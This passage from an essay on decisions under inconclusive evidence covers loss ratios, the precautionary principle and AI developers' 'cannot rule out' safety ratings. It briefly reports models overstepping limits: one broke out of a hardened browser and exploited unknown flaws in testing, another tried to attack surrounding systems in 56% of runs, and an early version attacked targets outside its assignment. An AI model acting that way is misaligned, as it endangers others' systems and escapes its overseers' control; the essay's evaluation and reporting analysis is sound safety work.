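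The effect of 2026 models on novices in a laboratory belongs in the category "not tested". In the 2025 trial, people with AI failed at assembling DNA partly because the models gave wrong answers, which newer models may give less often. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, software that lets a model plan and use other tools can also make it more capable. The older result could still hold, because better answers don't improve people's manual skill. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. But they had been badly wrong about the first trial and may have overcorrected.

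Repeating the trial for every new model would be impractical. According to the post for METR, the first one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models during it. The post proposes a large trial about twice a year, with several models in each, to check whether the quicker tests developers run before each release are still a good guide.

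That schedule would mean releasing some models before a trial had tested them. According to the post, this is acceptable if the developer can tighten a model's safeguards later and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. The schedule would not work for a model that anyone can download and keep, because the developer couldn't withdraw it if the next trial found a large uplift.

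## Decide and report when the result is inconclusive

Regulators and developers often have to decide before anyone has run the study that would settle the question. Suppose two regulators read the same evidence on a new food additive and agree that there is a 5% chance it causes serious illness, but one approves it and the other refuses. They disagree about how bad the illness would be, or about how much people would lose by going without the additive.

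An evaluator should report the evidence separately from the decision. If a report gives only the decision, readers can't tell whether to question the studies or the judgement about consequences.

### The odds at which it makes sense to proceed

Suppose first that the only options are to proceed or to hold back. If the additive is harmful, proceeding costs M, the cost of a missed harm. If it is harmless, holding back costs D, the cost of a needless delay. When the probability of harm is p, the expected cost of proceeding is pM and the expected cost of holding back is (1 − p)D. Proceeding is cheaper when pM is less than (1 − p)D, which means:

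p ÷ (1 − p) < D ÷ M

The left side is the odds of harm, which are 0.053 when the probability is 5%. Kaur, who derives the same rule for AI red-team tests, calls M ÷ D the loss ratio. A regulator who thinks a missed harm would be 10 times as bad as a needless delay should approve the additive, because 0.053 is below 1/10. A regulator who thinks it would be 100 times as bad should refuse.

The rule also shows how strong a null result has to be. The odds after a study are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so a null result justifies proceeding when:

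likelihood ratio < 1 ÷ (loss ratio × prior odds)

With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, the threshold is 1 ÷ (100 × 1), or 0.01, so the null result has to be more than 100 times as probable if the additive is harmless as if it is harmful. Few single studies are that informative. The table uses the earlier formula for a non-significant result and assumes that the studies are sound and independent.

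| Power of each study | Likelihood ratio of one null result | Null results needed to get below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.74 | 16 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 8 |
| 80% | 0.21 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 3 |
| 99% | 0.0105 | 2 |

The laboratory trial of AI and novices gave a likelihood ratio of 0.42 for a doubling of the odds of success. With even prior odds, this result would justify going ahead only if a missed harm were less than 2.4 times as bad as a needless delay.

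The threshold depends just as heavily on the prior. If the regulator had started from a 1% probability of harm instead of 50%, the threshold would be 0.99, and almost any null result would be enough to proceed. With a prior of 0.5%, the regulator could proceed without a study. People who want a particular answer can therefore get it by choosing the prior.

D and M are harder to agree on than the calculation that uses them. D includes more than lost sales, since patients may die while they wait for a useful drug. The company often bears most of the loss from delay while the public suffers most of the harm, so a company that counts only its own losses will use too low a loss ratio. Some people would also refuse to risk an irreversible catastrophe even when taking the risk has the lower expected loss, and they can express that view in the rule only by setting M very high.

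### Between approval and refusal

Regulators can usually do more than approve or refuse a product. They can restrict who uses it, allow wide release but monitor it, or grant a permission that is easy to withdraw. In the invented example below, a missed harm costs $1,000 million and a needless refusal costs $10 million. Monitoring costs $1 million and reduces the damage to $200 million by catching the harm early. Limited use gives up $6 million of the benefit but limits the damage to $40 million.

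| Option | Cost if harmless | Cost if harmful | Expected cost, 1% chance of harm | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 200.0 |
| Release with monitoring | 1 | 201 | **3.0** | 11.0 | 41.0 |
| Limited use | 6 | 40 | 6.3 | **7.7** | 12.8 |
| Refusal | 10 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.5 | **8.0** |

The cheapest option, in bold, changes with the probability of harm, but it is never full release. A regulator who considered only full release and refusal would refuse at a 5% probability of harm, although limited use costs less.

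These options work only under certain conditions. Monitoring has to reveal the harm soon enough to prevent most of it, so it wouldn't work for a cancer that appears 30 years later. A reversible release requires a product that someone can withdraw, unlike a downloadable AI model. Limited use helps if the permitted users are less likely to cause or suffer the harm, and it can keep much of the benefit. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a hacking model that OpenAI released in November 2026 to a small group of vetted customers. According to OpenAI, its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun to fix.

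Monitoring can also require a lot of compute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring takes "about 20% of compute overhead".

### When another study is worth its cost

A further study has value only if at least one of its possible results would change the decision. We use the same costs and a 5% chance of harm, and assume for now that the regulator can choose only full release or refusal. Without a study, the regulator refuses, at an expected cost of $9.5 million.

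Now suppose a company offers to run a study with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate. A null result would lower the odds of harm from 0.053 to 0.0055, which is below the threshold of 0.01, so the regulator would approve the product. Two mistakes are still possible:

- The product is harmful and the study misses it: 0.05 × 0.10 × $1,000 million = $5 million.
- The product is harmless and the study raises a false alarm: 0.95 × 0.05 × $10 million = about $0.5 million.

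The study lowers the expected cost from $9.5 million to about $5.5 million, so it is worth running if it costs less than about $4 million, including the cost of waiting for the result.

| Power of the study | Odds of harm after a null result | Decision after a null result | Most the study is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.011 | Refuse | Nothing |
| 90% | 0.0055 | Approve | $4.0 million |
| 99% | 0.0006 | Approve | $8.5 million |

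The study with 80% power would not help the regulator decide here, although most researchers would consider it adequate. Even a null result would leave the odds of harm just above the threshold, so the regulator would refuse approval whatever the study found. Calls for "more research" don't help with the decision if nobody can name a result that would change it.

The answer changes if the regulator can allow limited use, which costs $7.7 million at a 5% chance of harm. The study with 90% power can then save only $2.2 million. But the study with 80% power becomes worth about $1.4 million, because a significant result would lead the regulator to end the limited use.

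### How often precaution is a false alarm

When nobody can estimate the odds or agree on how bad each outcome would be, regulators fall back on a default. Supporters of the precautionary principle want regulators to act against a serious suspected harm before the evidence is conclusive, while opponents want evidence of harm first.

The best-known argument for precaution is the European Environment Agency's two-volume study *Late lessons from early warnings*. According to the introduction to the second volume (2013), the first volume (2001) drew twelve lessons from a selection of workplace, public health and environmental hazards. All of its case studies were missed harms, in which someone gave an early warning and no one took preventive action. The editors also asked industry representatives for cases of needless precaution, but received no suitable examples.

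In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged false alarms by searching the literature and interviewing experts. They counted a false alarm as genuine only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence had shown with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist.

Only four of the 88 cases qualified: a 1977 US decision to require warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, US officials' reluctance to allow food irradiation, extra planting in 1971 to guard against a crop disease that did not return, and a 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu. Hansen and Tickner judged about a third of the 88 to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. In most of the rest, regulators had never acted, critics had considered only part of the risk, or the precaution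 had created a risk of its own.

The swine flu campaign shows that a reasonable decision can result in a false alarm. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at a US base fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 flu, and one died. The government set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. The campaign vaccinated about 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. The 1968 pandemic had cost an estimated $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss of that size, a 3.5% chance of such a pandemic would have justified the campaign's budget. This calculation leaves out the deaths that the campaign caused. One adviser proposed making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer signal, but some others thought that distribution would then take too long.

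In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the more basic objection that a strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because action and inaction both carry risks. For example, injecting 200 million people with a new vaccine is a precaution against flu, but keeping the vaccine in storage is also a precaution, against side effects. He also argues that people who invoke the principle tend to notice some of these risks and overlook others. He accepts a narrower version of the principle for potential catastrophes.

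Hansen and Tickner's own material illustrates Sunstein's point well. Nitrites in cured meat can form carcinogens, but they also prevent botulism. US officials rejected a ban in the 1970s, lowered the permitted amount and required an additive that blocks the carcinogens from forming. The decision rule handles such cases if D includes the harms of holding back. Sunstein's criticism therefore defeats a principle that counts only the new product's risks, but not a justified high loss ratio.

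Case selection is a problem for both sides. A history of missed harms can show how warnings went unheeded, but not what share of warnings turn out to be right. Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases do not provide that share either, because most came from a few earlier publications, some by critics of regulation. To calculate a false-alarm rate, researchers would need a list of all precautionary measures and later evidence about each risk. That evidence may never arrive once a ban has ended the exposure.

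The definition of a false alarm is also strict. Vaccination in the UK fell after the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine was falsely linked to autism, but the case does not count because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised the original version of the review, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, for labelling some very uncertain risks "real", for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. These are serious objections to Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced".

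Even a reliable count would not settle the dispute, because the right default depends on what is at stake in each case. At a loss ratio of 100, precaution is the better choice when there is more than one real harm for every 100 false alarms. At a loss ratio of 2, there must be more than one real harm for every two false alarms.

### "We cannot rule it out"

AI developers have adopted a precautionary default for some dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether the model had reached that threshold. But the model clearly outperformed its predecessor on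 related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards.

The safeguards included classifiers (separate AI models that block dangerous exchanges) and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests and to require moderately more computing. It said it might remove the protections if further testing showed they were unnecessary, so the precaution was reversible.

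OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* treats the agent as "High" risk in biology and chemistry, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. An OpenAI employee told Fortune (2025) that releasing it without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI repeated the biological rating in its *GPT-5* system card. In February 2026 it gave its first precautionary "High" rating for cybersecurity, and the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* explains that decision in nearly the same words.

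The next level, "Critical", covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that preliminary tests could not rule out that level for GPT-6 Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all agentic uses of the model.

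Further tests resolved the uncertainty within four weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model, Astra, scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones. While taking that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser. On 1 September OpenAI rated the model "Critical", and it planned to restrict the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first.

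In each case the developer reversed the burden of proof, much as an equivalence test does, and applied the stricter safeguards unless the evidence excluded the capability. For Astra, later evidence supported the precaution. The biological ratings are harder to judge, because a developer can repeat "cannot rule out" for each new model without finding out whether the concern was justified. None of these documents gives a probability, a loss ratio or a test result that would have ruled the capability out.

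The companies also went ahead with all of these releases despite "cannot rule out" findings, because they decided that safeguards had made release acceptable. The important evidence was now about the safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on other defences to catch the rest.

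Another OpenAI test gave the models a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Sol was a useful positive control, but OpenAI's post does not give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate an upper bound for Astra. In the UK government test described earlier, an early version of Astra did attack targets outside its assignment. Differences in the version and tasks may explain the different results, but a zero in one setting still guarantees little about another.

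### Companies that judge themselves

In *Risky Business*, the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative praised OpenAI's first precautionary rating as an example for other developers. Critics have focused on who sets the rules and who checks them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its policy contained no public definition of ASL-4, yet the company announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy. That answers the charge that Anthropic broke a current rule, but it also confirms that the company can change the rule. Constantin reported that OpenAI also began rewriting its framework after Astra neared the "Critical" threshold.

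Outsiders also struggle to check whether a company has done what it claims. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post by someone who tracks developers' safety claims, says OpenAI's security standard is so vague that a claim to have met it is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

A "High" or "Critical" rating usually goes against the company's interests, so it is more credible than a rating that clears the model, although it also makes the model look powerful. Outside evaluators should look most closely at the judgement that the safeguards are good enough, because that judgement favours the company.

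Outside evaluators may not be in a good position to decide and report that a result is inconclusive. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between developers and outside evaluators, and possible conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, since the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It is preparing to do this work, so it has an interest in the proposal, but its point about timing is sound.

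More access may also mean less independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises an industry group's standard for evaluators because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator who hopes for another invitation has a reason to be lenient, and Bak-Coleman argues that the standard can't prevent such leniency. Companies could reduce the problem by letting someone else choose and pay the evaluators, and by stating publicly, before the tests begin, what evidence would change their decision.

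### Three sentences rewritten

A reader can check a decision only if the report states what the evidence ruled out. The rewritten versions below reuse the invented figures from earlier sections.

| Misleading sentence | Better version |
|---|---|
| "There is no evidence of harm." | "Illness affected 30 of 1,000 users and 25 of 1,000 non-users. The 95% interval runs from 9 fewer cases per 1,000 to 19 more. This excludes 20 or more extra cases per 1,000, but not the 10 that we had set as the smallest harm of concern." |
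| "People are exposed only at safe levels." | "Adults take in an estimated 0.5 micrograms per kilogram a day from food, a tenth of the tolerable intake. This excludes an excessive intake from food unless the estimate is more than ten times too low. We did not assess children or skin contact." |
| "No harmful outputs were observed." | "The model gave no harmful output in 520 responses, one to each of 26 versions of 20 requests. Allowing for the similarity between versions, this excludes a rate above about 1.2% on requests like these. It does not exclude 1 in 1,000, and we did not test attackers who adapt their requests." |

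The better versions are longer, mostly because they include numbers the researchers already had. If there is room for only one sentence, it should give the largest harm the study could not exclude.

### A short reporting template

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for clean red-team results, including the exact counts of harmful outputs and trials, the success rate against a positive control, and the likelihood ratio. Developers often leave out even these counts. In a preliminary review of nine reports on advanced models, Kaur found only one result that gave both.

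The shorter version here adapts Kaur's fields so that they also suit studies of substances.

| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| Harm | The specific harm, the smallest size of concern, and who set that size and when |
| Detection | The detection limit or the elicitation method, and the result of a positive control |
| Exposure | Who received how much and for how long, or who had access to the model and with which safeguards |
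| Counts | Harmful events and independent trials in each group, with the unit (person, animal, prompt or campaign) |
| Result | The estimate, its interval, and the largest harm not excluded |
| Weight | The likelihood ratio for the smallest harm of concern |
| Not tested | People, doses, time periods and types of attack that the study left out |
| Decision | Prior odds, loss ratio, the resulting threshold and the option chosen |
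| Review | The result that would change the decision, and the date of the next review |

The researchers can fill in the first seven rows, apart from the smallest harm of concern, which they should agree with the decision-maker beforehand. The decision-maker is responsible for the last two rows and should sign them separately. Kaur's template also has a field called "observed power", but this field uses an effect size fixed in advance, so it avoids the error that Hoenig and Heisey criticised. Where a harm is too rare for any feasible test to exclude, Kaur recommends saying so openly and naming the other evidence behind the decision.
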